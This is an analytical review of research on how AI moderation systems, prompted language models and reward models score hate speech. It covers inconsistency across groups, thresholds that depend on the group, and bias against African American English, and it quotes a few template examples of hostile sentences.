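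Each hateful sentence began with "All" or "Some", followed by a group and a hostile phrase such as "are criminals" or "are ruining our country". Most then added one of 25 weak incitements, 25 strong incitements ("and they need to be wiped out") or 20 calls to action. The groups included Muslims, veterans, single parents, anti-vaxxers and members of the Ku Klux Klan (KKK), and the sentences also used slurs for several groups.

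The paper reports 55 hostile phrases and 958,500 hateful sentences, but these numbers are inconsistent. Combining two quantifiers, 125 groups, 55 phrases and 71 endings (the 70 additions plus no addition) gives 976,250 sentences, while using 54 phrases gives exactly 958,500. The stated 7,668 sentences per group also equals 2 × 54 × 71, so the experiment almost certainly used 54 phrases. Adding the 318,750 positive and 60,000 neutral sentences gives a total of 1,337,250, which is 500 more than the paper states. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the findings.

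Of the 7,668 hateful sentences about each group, 4,860 ended with a strong incitement or a call to action, and only 108 had no added incitement. A group's average score therefore mostly reflects how the systems scored threats and calls for harm rather than plain insults.

Fasching and Lelkes asked the prompted models to write T if a text needed flagging or F if it was safe, followed by a rating from 1 to 10, where 5 meant moderate hate speech and 10 meant extreme hate speech. They left out a definition of hate speech to see each model's own standard. The table shows the average scores for hateful sentences about "woke people".

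| System | What the score measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | Confidence | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | Severity | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Severity | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Severity | 0.538 |
| Perspective | Toxicity | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | Severity | 0.464 |
| OpenAI endpoint | Confidence | 0.417 |

The gap of 0.526 between the highest and lowest scores overstates how much the systems disagree, because the scores measure different things. A 0.9 from an endpoint indicates high confidence that the text is hateful, while a 0.9 from a prompted model indicates that the text is extreme. A moderator could be certain that an insult is hate speech and still rate it only moderately severe. The published spreads for the prompted models are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that the researchers converted a rating r to (r − 1)/9. If so, GPT-4o's 0.464 corresponds to a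 rating of about 5.2, slightly above "moderate hate speech", which is compatible with flagging most of the sentences.

Comparing the two endpoints avoids this problem, since both return a confidence score. In these tests, Mistral's endpoint flagged texts scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. Mistral's average score for "woke people" was far above its threshold, while OpenAI's was close to its own. OpenAI's endpoint probably left many of these sentences unflagged, because its scores for them varied widely. A site that switched endpoints could see a large change in removals without changing its rules.

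The OpenAI endpoint also scored the same phrases at 0.814 when they were about Christians, nearly twice as high as for "woke people". Mistral's endpoint gave similar scores for the two groups, 0.970 and 0.943. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI's endpoint is closer to a definition of hate speech limited to protected characteristics such as religion. HateCheck's definition has that limit, so it doesn't count abuse of a political group as hate speech, although a call to exterminate the group would still break most rules on violence. The seven systems' averages fit this explanation, as they were generally higher for sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769) than for ideology and education (0.557 each).

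The same wording can also mean different things when applied to different groups. The design attaches every phrase to every group, so it produces sentences like "Some racists are evil" and "Some KKK members are violent", which few policies would prohibit. A good moderator should therefore score some groups differently. Differences between systems on the same group and the same sentences are stronger evidence of inconsistency. On 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2.

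Fasching and Lelkes also call a system inconsistent if its scores vary widely. But the sentences ranged from "are too sensitive" to calls for extermination, so a system that distinguishes between them should give a wide range of scores. On their measure, the OpenAI endpoint was the least consistent, with a gap of 0.747 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Mistral's was the most consistent, with a gap of 0.014, because it scored nearly everything close to the maximum.

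To check the prompt's effect, they tried ten versions on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences, running each version ten times. The versions differed in length, definition, scale and output format. Within each model, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.9. The choice among these four models mattered much more than the choice of prompt. In Hu's small open models, by contrast, swapping two answer letters could reverse the balance of errors. The larger models may be steadier, but the sentences may also have been easier, since many openly called for violence.

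### Thresholds that depend on the group

The prompted models returned both a verdict and a rating, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate the rating at which each model began to flag. For each group they fitted a logistic curve, P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs)), where s is the rating and a and b can differ between groups. The estimated threshold for a group is s = −a/b, where its curve reaches 50%.

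Within a single model, these thresholds differed by group. Mistral Large's threshold was about 0.4 for Christians and woke people and about 0.5 for Asians. A rating of 5 probably converts to 0.44, so the model would usually flag a sentence it rated 5 if the sentence was about Christians, but not if it was about Asians. Fasching and Lelkes found similar differences in all four prompted models and take them as a possible sign of systematic bias.

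The higher threshold for Asians doesn't necessarily mean they are less protected. If a model rates a hostile sentence about Asians at 8 and the same sentence about Christians at 5, it will flag both despite the different thresholds. Users are affected by the share of sentences flagged for each group, which depends on both the ratings and the threshold.

"Threshold" also only loosely describes how these models reached a verdict, because the prompt asked for T or F before the rating, so the models were not comparing a finished score with a cut-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing the most severe slurs, which put their estimated thresholds for those words at effectively zero. With so few unflagged sentences, the curve can't locate a threshold precisely. Mistral Large's estimates of above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs are also uncertain, because it frequently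 refused to rate sentences containing slurs.

Because of the mismatch between verdict and rating, two platforms using the same model and prompt can make different decisions. If one removes whatever the model marks T and the other removes everything rated 6 or higher, their decisions will differ more for some groups than for others. The second platform applies the same threshold to all groups, but that doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Both endpoints appear to use a uniform threshold, and as Fasching and Lelkes point out, any bias can already be present in the scores.

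### Praise, slurs and false positives

The positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", were meant to measure false positives. Without slurs, their average score was below 0.02 on most systems and about 0.1 on Perspective and Mistral's endpoint. The paper calls these averages false positive rates, but a false positive rate is the share of sentences wrongly flagged. An average of 0.1 could come from a system that gives 1.0 to one sentence in ten and 0 to the rest, which would wrongly flag 10%, or from one that gives every sentence 0.1, which would flag none at Perspective's or Mistral's threshold.

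Some of the high scores were for praise of groups that few people would consider harmless. Mistral's endpoint gave more than 0.99 to praise for white nationalists and KKK members, while OpenAI's gave 0.02 and 0.03. With roughly 90 groups that aren't slurs, those two scores alone would add about 0.02 to Mistral's average, which is as much as the whole average of most other systems. Mistral's endpoint also averaged above 0.1 on praise for blind people, white-collar workers and Republicans. These are much clearer mistakes, although scores that low may not have led to many flags. Perspective averaged 0.596 on praise for "stupid people", probably because of the word "stupid".

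Whether praise for the KKK is a false positive depends on the policy. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, which praise for the KKK doesn't explicitly contain. Dynamic, another hate-speech dataset, uses a definition that includes glorifying or endorsing hateful organisations. Mistral's endpoint was therefore wrong and OpenAI's right under HateCheck's definition, and the reverse was true under Dynamic's.

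The systems' scores differed even more for slurs. When the positive sentences contained an anti-Black slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 depending on the slur, while those of OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Across all seven systems, positive sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur averaged 0.616, compared with 0.526 for antisemitic slurs and 0.519 for homophobic ones.

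Claude's high scores for sentences like "All [slur] are great people" should not count as over-flagging, because the writer has still chosen a contemptuous name for the group, and a compliment doesn't undo that. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate speech, so by their own classification the low scores from OpenAI's endpoint are the errors. Under HateCheck's definition, a slur alone is not enough to make a sentence hateful, and the slur could be reclaimed. But this would be an unusual way to talk about one's own group, and nothing in the sentence identifies the speaker. For a platform that bans slurs from outsiders, flagging the sentence seems the better default.

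These sentences can't show whether Claude reacts to the word or to how the writer uses it. A model that flags every text containing a slur would get the same high scores here, and would also flag a victim's complaint that quotes the slur. HateCheck's counter-speech and reclaimed-slur tests are better suited to that question because their labels depend on how the writer uses the hateful words.

### From disagreement to accuracy

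Fasching and Lelkes measured disagreement between systems, which shows that the systems can't all be right but doesn't identify which are wrong. They are now comparing the scores with people's perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Template sentences also leave out coded language, context and ordinary conversation. Jigsaw's engineers acknowledge a similar limitation of their own templates in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, saying that synthetic comments miss the "complexity and variety of real comments". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) therefore added a test set of nearly two million human-labelled comments, 450,000 of them annotated with the identities they mention.

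In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) did measure errors against human labels. In 2024 they tested five commercial services, all fixed classifiers rather than prompted models. The table shows the false positive rates on three of their datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about minority groups, Civil Comments contains longer reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts.

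| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 8% | 44% |
| Google | 39% | 58% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 20% | 61% |
| OpenAI endpoint | 6% | 17% | 41% |
| Perspective | 1% | 3% | 42% |

Perspective had a low false positive rate on ToxiGen, but it missed 75% of the hateful statements there. By contrast, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless. Every service had its highest false positive rate on HateXplain, so a service's rate on one dataset is a poor guide to its rate on another.

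To isolate the effect of naming a group, Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. Using "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, while the broader LGBTQ+ label raised it by 0.05. OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased of the five. The difference was generally smaller in hateful sentences, where other words had already pushed the score towards its maximum. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the services learned to associate minority terms with hate speech from their training data, as Jigsaw's classifier had. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the study's neutral minority terms were labelled as hate speech.

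They also read a sample of 928 false positives and recorded the likely cause of each. The group's name seemed to trigger the flag in an otherwise neutral sentence in 15% of the causes recorded for OpenAI's endpoint, 27% for Microsoft's and 6% for Perspective. In another 10% of OpenAI's cases and 13% of Perspective's, they thought the dataset's label was wrong and the text was hateful.

Perspective still makes the kind of mistake that Jigsaw described in 2017. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a test on text written by language models, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of 15%. One of the wrongly flagged texts began "Gay people are awesome". Most of the other detectors tested had the same problem with this group.

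### Newer prompted models

Two studies from autumn 2026 returned to HateCheck with current models. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. They used the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. For group g, they defined the excess error as

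Δ(g) = average over templates t of [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other six groups h],

where e is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because the comparison stays within a template, a group can't look worse merely because its sentences are harder.

Harmless sentences showed little bias of this kind. Some groups seemed to attract more wrong flags in the full test suite, largely because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. The difference mostly disappeared when groups were compared on identical templates. This is good evidence that these four models no longer flag a short English sentence just because it names one of the seven groups.

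Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.2%. It judged "Women are just so sickening" harmless, for example. It missed only about 0.9% of the same sentences about the average other group, so its excess error for women was 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's excess was 4.4 points and GLM's was 1.6. Hy4's verdict depended on which group was named in 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax, so not all current models share this weakness. One of the BERT classifiers in the original HateCheck study had a similar weakness. It classified 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with about 70% of those about the other groups.

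The models' explanations suggest why the verdicts differed. For 22 of the 30 sentences about women that Hy4 missed, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but it flagged the same sentence about another group and cited that group's protected status. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but a human reviewer who read only the explanation about women might find it reasonable, and would need to see the paired sentence to notice the double standard. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't eliminate the gap. It also made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention by name.

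Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models to reduce differences between groups. That would help with a weakness that only one model has, such as Hy4's with women, if the other models outvoted it. It would help less with errors that models share. Wang and Song found that all four of their models were wrong on the same sentence 9.5 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors were insults aimed at an individual for reasons unrelated to group membership, which the models labeled as hate speech but HateCheck does not.

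High scores on HateCheck are also a poor guide to performance on real posts. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna with each dataset's definition in the prompt. Averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, Sol's F1 score fell from 0.976 on HateCheck to 0.776 on HateXplain, and Luna's fell from 0.974 to 0.677. On HateXplain, Luna found 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 44% of the acceptable posts. Sol flagged fewer posts. It found 78% of the hateful ones, 64% of its flags were correct, and it flagged about 20% of the acceptable posts.

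HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training, as Paschalides and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger difference may be that HateCheck's labels are unusually clear, whereas HateXplain's annotators disagreed about nearly half of the posts. Much of the difficulty is in telling offensive language from hateful language. When Paschalides and colleagues let Sol choose between "hate", "offensive" and "normal", it labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate.

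The same boundary causes errors in trained classifiers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores from the best classifiers in several languages. On average, 38% of these tweets were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. A moderator that treated every group's name fairly would still have to distinguish these posts from hate speech. Neither HateCheck's short sentences nor the 125-group templates test this in realistic form.

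## African American English in moderators and reward models

A post's grammar, spelling and word choice can show which group its writer belongs to, even if the post doesn't name any group. Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent rules. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at more than 30 million. Some researchers call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English. Many Black Americans don't use it, or use it only in some settings, and some people who use it aren't Black.

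AAE differs from mainstream American English partly in grammar. "He be working" means that he works regularly, "ain't nobody" uses two negatives to express one, and speakers can omit "is" or "are". Online, writers often spell words as they pronounce them, as in "Imma" for "I'm going to". Some everyday AAE expressions contain words that other Americans consider rude. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and AAE speakers don't hear it as toxic. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the mainstream one 6%.

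### Bias in the labels of older classifiers

Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such scores in two collections of tweets often used to train classifiers. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. To estimate whether a tweet was in AAE, the researchers used a statistical model of vocabulary that an earlier team had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race.

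Tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The correlation with the hate speech label was slightly negative in the smaller collection and only 0.14 in the larger. The harm therefore depends on whether a platform removes all offensive content or only hate speech.

A classifier trained on the smaller collection classified 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive "white-aligned" tweets, whose vocabulary resembled that of white Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). Since it got only 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, at most about 12% of them can have been labelled inoffensive in the test data, and it achieved its high accuracy by classifying nearly all of them as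 offensive.

This alone doesn't show that the annotators were biased. The tweets in the smaller collection came from a search for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) explains that some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search returned too many AAE tweets, and mostly ones with strong language. Even fair annotators would then have produced a link between AAE and offensiveness.

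In a separate test of annotators, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets. Five people judged each tweet under each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how often people answered "yes" for the AAE tweets.

| What annotators knew | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
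|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same, so the way researchers collected them can't explain the difference. Annotators who saw only the text seem to have judged some ordinary AAE by the norms of mainstream English. Part of the drop may have occurred because annotators realized the study concerned race and avoided answers that might look prejudiced. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as white, and the experiment doesn't establish how AAE speakers would have answered.

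Davidson and colleagues found that the problem went beyond these two collections. They trained simple word-counting classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, then ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language closely matched that of either Black or white Americans. The table shows selected results.

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
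|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 25,000 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 92,000 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| 20,000 tweets, labelled by researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 6,900 tweets, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 17,000 tweets, labelled by researchers | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |

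The activists had experience with feminism and anti-racism, but a classifier trained on their labels flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often. The racism label in the last row was the only one clearly applied less often to black-aligned tweets, and that classifier hardly ever used it.

Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so a higher share of flags doesn't necessarily mean a higher false positive rate. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared tweets that contained the same word, either "bitch" or a variant of the n-word ending in "-a", which many Black Americans use casually. The classifier trained on the 25,000 tweets flagged almost every tweet containing either word, whether the tweet was black-aligned or white-aligned. The n-word variant appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, while "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%.

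Those two words can account for about 3.3 points of the 13.8-point gap in that classifier's combined flags for hate speech and offensive language. The rest must come from other words and spellings, including other swear words. Davidson and colleagues expect that harmless features of AAE also contribute, because the training data associates them with negative labels.

Raising a toxicity model's threshold doesn't necessarily stop it from flagging harmless text more often in African American English (AAE) than in mainstream English. In *How AI Fails* (2025), one model had a higher false positive rate on AAE at every threshold except the extremes.

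### Counting flips for five kinds of speaker

A prompted moderator doesn't learn from a set of moderation labels in this way, but the model behind it has learned from a lot of text by people with the same attitudes. Malik and colleagues tested four such models in May and June 2024. They used 3,000 sentences, of which human annotators had labelled 600 hateful and the rest not hateful. The researchers made ten versions of each sentence, one naming and one imitating a speaker from each of five groups. The prompt asked for "hateful" or "not hateful" and gave no definition. Each cell of the table gives the flip rate when the prompt named the speaker's ethnicity, followed by the flip rate when the sentence was in dialect.

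| Speaker | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 2.3% / 8.5% | 13.3% / 20.0% | 3.7% / 10.1% | 24.0% / 14.4% |
| British | 1.8% / 10.5% | 10.0% / 20.6% | 3.2% / 12.6% | 12.7% / 12.6% |
| Indian | 2.2% / 10.7% | 12.5% / 20.9% | 3.3% / 12.0% | 22.9% / 14.1% |
| Jamaican | 1.9% / 7.7% | 11.5% / 22.6% | 3.5% / 8.9% | 18.5% / 12.1% |
| Singaporean | 1.8% / 10.5% | 9.5% / 23.0% | 3.0% / 12.0% | 12.4% / 15.3% |

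African American English (AAE) doesn't stand out in the dialect figures. It flipped fewer of GPT-3.5's verdicts than any other dialect did. If a high flip rate were a sign of prejudice, these models would appear prejudiced mainly against speakers from Britain, India and Singapore.

AAE flipped about 256 of GPT-4-turbo's 3,000 verdicts. This 8.5% flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes, which determines how they affect users. If all 256 had gone from harmless to hateful, the model would have wrongly flagged almost 11% more of the harmless sentences, and AAE speakers would have lost acceptable posts. If all had gone from hateful to harmless, it would have missed about 43% more of the hateful sentences, and the people they attacked would have had less protection.

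The models' judgments flipped from harmless to hateful more often for AAE and Jamaican English than for the other dialects, but this doesn't mean that the models flagged most harmless AAE.

The paper is also inconsistent about the overall pattern. Its introduction describes more flips among sentences that were originally harmless, but its results section says that GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B tended to keep their harmless verdicts and changed many of their hateful ones. The results section suggests that, in these two strongest models, dialect changed verdicts from hateful to harmless more often than the reverse.

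In all four models, adding "The African American person said" to a sentence flipped more verdicts than adding the same phrase with any other ethnicity. The sentence itself stays unchanged, so rewriting errors cannot explain the flips. The gap over the British version was 11 percentage points in Llama-3-8B but only half a point in GPT-4-turbo, or 15 of 3,000 sentences. These totals count flips in both directions, so they show that the models reacted more strongly to this label, but not whether it made them more or less likely to flag a sentence.

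The dialect figures are harder to trust because Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentences into dialect. The researchers checked random samples and concluded that the rewriting had kept the meaning, but it seems to have changed in some of their own examples. One hateful sentence expressed a wish to shoot some children. In the British version, the speaker was "proper gutted" about the youngsters and recommended a bashing. Llama-3-8B judged this version, which was still violent but much milder, not hateful.

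In another example, a harmless remark about putting something back after a procedure was rewritten in AAE. The rewrite added several phrases, including one about having no time for mess, and Llama-3-8B labeled it hateful. The label is wrong, since nothing in the longer version is hateful. But the rewrite changed both the content and the dialect, so it is unclear which change caused the error.

Llama-3-8B refused 372 times to write the dialect, and these refusals may have added many more flips, because a moderator should judge a polite refusal harmless. Most of the refusals were probably responses to hateful sentences. If all of them were, and the researchers left them in the test, they would account for about a quarter of GPT-4-turbo's 1,440 dialect flips, and each would be a flip from hateful to harmless.

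### Machine-made and natural dialect

To measure the effect of dialect, researchers need pairs of texts that differ only in dialect. They can convert a mainstream English text with rule-based software, have a language model rewrite it, or ask a speaker of the dialect to do so. The automatic methods produce large test sets cheaply, but they may combine features in ways that no speaker of African American English (AAE) would. If a moderator treats such a text worse than the original, the cause may be AAE, a change in meaning, or simply unnatural English.

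In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) used fixed rules to convert statements from ToxiGen into ten varieties of English, then asked three small models to rate the toxicity of each statement from 1 to 5. When the ratings were grouped into three levels, Aya-23 matched the human ratings on 61.2% of the standard English statements and 57.1% of the African American English ones. A model based on Mistral NeMo matched them on 63.5% and 59.4%.

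A loss of four points matters to AAE speakers, but the Mistral NeMo model did even worse on several other dialects, including Australian, Indian and Singaporean English. Lower accuracy could mean that the models rated AAE as either too toxic or not toxic enough. The prompt was also unusual for a moderator, because it described the statements as being in various dialects and asked the model to rate how much the dialect had affected its judgement.

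In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately and added controls for bad translations. They tested filters that screen requests to image generators, including OpenAI's moderation endpoint. These filters are trained classifiers, not prompted moderators. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests in five dialects. A different model translated the rewrites back, and automatic scorers found almost no change in meaning or toxicity.

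The filters' mistakes went in opposite directions. NSFW-T, an open classifier, flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in mainstream English and 32.4% in AAE. For example, its toxicity score for a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the description was written in AAE. It also caught 88% of the harmful requests in AAE, compared with 72% in mainstream English, so AAE had much the same effect as lowering the filter's threshold.

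OpenAI's endpoint caught 30.0% of the harmful requests in mainstream English and 26.9% in African American English (AAE), a difference of about 69 requests. A third filter, LatentGuard, caught more of the harmful requests in AAE (52%) than in mainstream English (37%), which is an improvement, but its false positive rate was also higher in AAE (8.1% versus 3.8%). Kim and colleagues call the higher catch rate over-flagging, but that term fits only the increase in false positives.

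To check whether the filters were reacting to unusual spelling in general, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the mainstream requests. They kept adding errors until a text-comparison model judged the misspelt version to be as far from the original as the dialect version was. They then subtracted the effect of the errors from the effect of the dialect:

bias gap = (dialect rate − mainstream rate) − (misspelt rate − mainstream rate).

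The remaining gap was as large as 28 points for one combination of filter and dialect. The researchers conclude that the filters react to features of the dialects themselves. Their control is better than back-translation alone, because a strange but understandable rewrite can keep its meaning when translated back. It still can't rule out that GPT-5.4's version of a dialect exaggerates the features that trigger the filters.

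*LLMs Silently Correct* starts instead from 17,479 tweets written by AAE speakers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into mainstream English and then back into AAE. Six open models with between 14 and 70 billion parameters labelled the versions as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the original tweet and its mainstream translation received different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs.

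Machine translation remains a problem here, but now it affects the mainstream version. The paper deals with it by using the translation back into AAE as a check. If a model gives the original tweet and the back-translation the same label, the meaning has probably survived. For those tweets, the researchers calculated how often the mainstream version also received that label:

cDGI = P(AAE label = mainstream label, given that AAE label = back-translated label).

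They also restricted this measure to back-translations that three native speakers of AAE had judged natural. For Gemma-3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, agreement between the original and the mainstream version rose only from 84.9% to 86.6% under these conditions. So faulty translation seems to explain at most a small part of Gemma's disagreements. This may even be an overestimate, since the check also removes borderline tweets whose labels would be unstable even with a good translation.

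This is good evidence that a change of dialect can alter how a current model reads natural AAE. But the models were classifying sentiment, and a tweet whose label changes from neutral to negative might still be acceptable under a hate-speech policy. The measure also doesn't show which dialect the models treat more harshly.

Other research does find that models tend to judge AAE negatively. *LLMs Silently Correct* describes a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who gave models tweets in AAE and mainstream versions of the same tweets, then examined the models' judgements of the writers' personality, employability and criminality. Prejudice against AAE persisted even in models that showed less open racial bias. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar pattern across ten models from several parts of the world. Nine showed a raised association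 between AAE and negative adjectives when the speaker was a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate.

The theory only partly fits Malik and colleagues' results. Dialect flipped more verdicts than naming the speaker did in three of the four models, but the same was true of British English, which the theory doesn't predict. A model may also associate a dialect with unflattering adjectives and still apply a hate-speech policy correctly. These studies offer a plausible reason for the extra flags on harmless AAE, but they don't measure how often a moderator wrongly flags it.

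Newer models still understand AAE less well than standard English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten in their own dialect. Every model family did worse on the AAE versions. In a related test of nine smaller open models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random misspellings and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points, so unfamiliar spelling can't be the whole explanation. Moderation is a different task, but a model that misreads AAE in a reasoning problem could also misread it in a post.

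### Seventeen reward models

Unlike a prompted moderator, a reward model has no written policy that a developer could edit to correct a bias. If it consistently scores African American English (AAE) lower, that bias could therefore carry over into the chatbots that developers train with it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 openly available reward models judged AAE less accurately and whether they gave it lower scores.

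The accuracy test used RewardBench, a collection of questions that each come with a better and a worse reply. Removing examples with computer code left 1,843. Two sets of ten rules then converted the questions and replies into African American English, one by changing the grammar and the other by changing spellings to reflect pronunciation. A reward model was right if it gave the better reply the higher score.

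All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions. The average drop was 4 percentage points, or about 74 examples, and individual drops ranged from 1 to 7 points. For 12 of the models, the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Both replies were in AAE, so a uniform penalty on the dialect would have lowered both scores without changing which was higher. The drop therefore shows that the models were worse at telling good replies from bad ones in AAE.

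The mistakes could make a chatbot either too permissive or too cautious. When the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" was in mainstream English, one reward model scored a refusal higher. In the AAE version, it gave the higher score to a reply that supplied a PIN. Another model correctly scored a sympathetic answer higher for a question about where to have a sick dog put down, but scored a refusal higher when the answers were in AAE.

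Mire and colleagues tested whether the models generally gave AAE lower scores by comparing each reply's score with that of its converted version. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the average difference divided by a standard deviation), ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, the mainstream version scored higher in about 67% of pairs for the model with the smallest gap and 85% for the model with the largest.

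They then repeated the comparison with 2,365 human-written pairs, most of which consisted of an AAE tweet and a person's rewrite of it in mainstream English. The table shows that the results were very different. The 17 models include 12 ordinary reward models and five chatbots whose scores come from direct preference optimisation (DPO). A DPO score is log(probability after training / probability before training), which measures how much more likely a reply has become through preference training.

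| Pairs and models | Mainstream scored higher | AAE scored higher | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-converted, all 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written, all 17 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Human-written, 12 ordinary reward models | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Human-written, 5 DPO models | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In the human-written pairs, more of these models favoured AAE than mainstream English. This is evidence against a general preference for mainstream English, which should have appeared in both tests. The strongest preferences for AAE all came from DPO models, and the ordinary reward models were evenly split.

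One possible explanation is that the reward models were penalising converted text. The AAE reply was the conversion in the machine-converted pairs, whereas the mainstream version was the rewrite in most of the human-written pairs. A model that favoured more natural-sounding text would therefore tend to favour mainstream English in the first test and AAE in the second, even if dialect itself did not affect its scores.

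The converted replies may have looked more like mainstream English with mistakes than like AAE. AAE-speaking linguistics students gave the output of the pronunciation rules on social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In one of the published replies, the rules turned "upload" into "uploat". The vocabulary model that Sap and colleagues used assigned the better replies an average AAE share of 6% before conversion and 10% afterwards, compared with 39% for the natural AAE texts.

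*LLMs Silently Correct* cites earlier work showing that synthetic AAE understates the effects of real dialect, but in this case synthetic AAE may have overstated them. The paper also found that grammatical features such as "ain't nobody" most strongly triggered models' preference for continuing a text in mainstream English. A conversion tool could hide a bias by producing too few of these features, or create the appearance of one by producing odd combinations.

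The results on human-written pairs don't conclusively favour the reward models either. Reward models are trained to score a chatbot's reply to a question, but these texts were mostly tweets, and Mire and colleagues had to leave the question blank. A model's score for an isolated tweet may be a poor guide to how it would score an AAE reply to a request for help. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and call for human-written pairs in the usual question-and-answer format.

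Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models rewarded replies in the same dialect as the question. Even when the question was in AAE, all 17 models gave the mainstream reply a higher average score. The researchers see this as evidence that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. But the AAE replies were produced with the same conversion rules, so their unnatural wording could again explain the lower scores.

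A reply in mainstream English isn't necessarily the wrong one. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suitable for its role than one that used mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct* reports that Black users want to choose when a model uses AAE. A reward model that always scored replies in the user's own dialect higher would also take away that choice.

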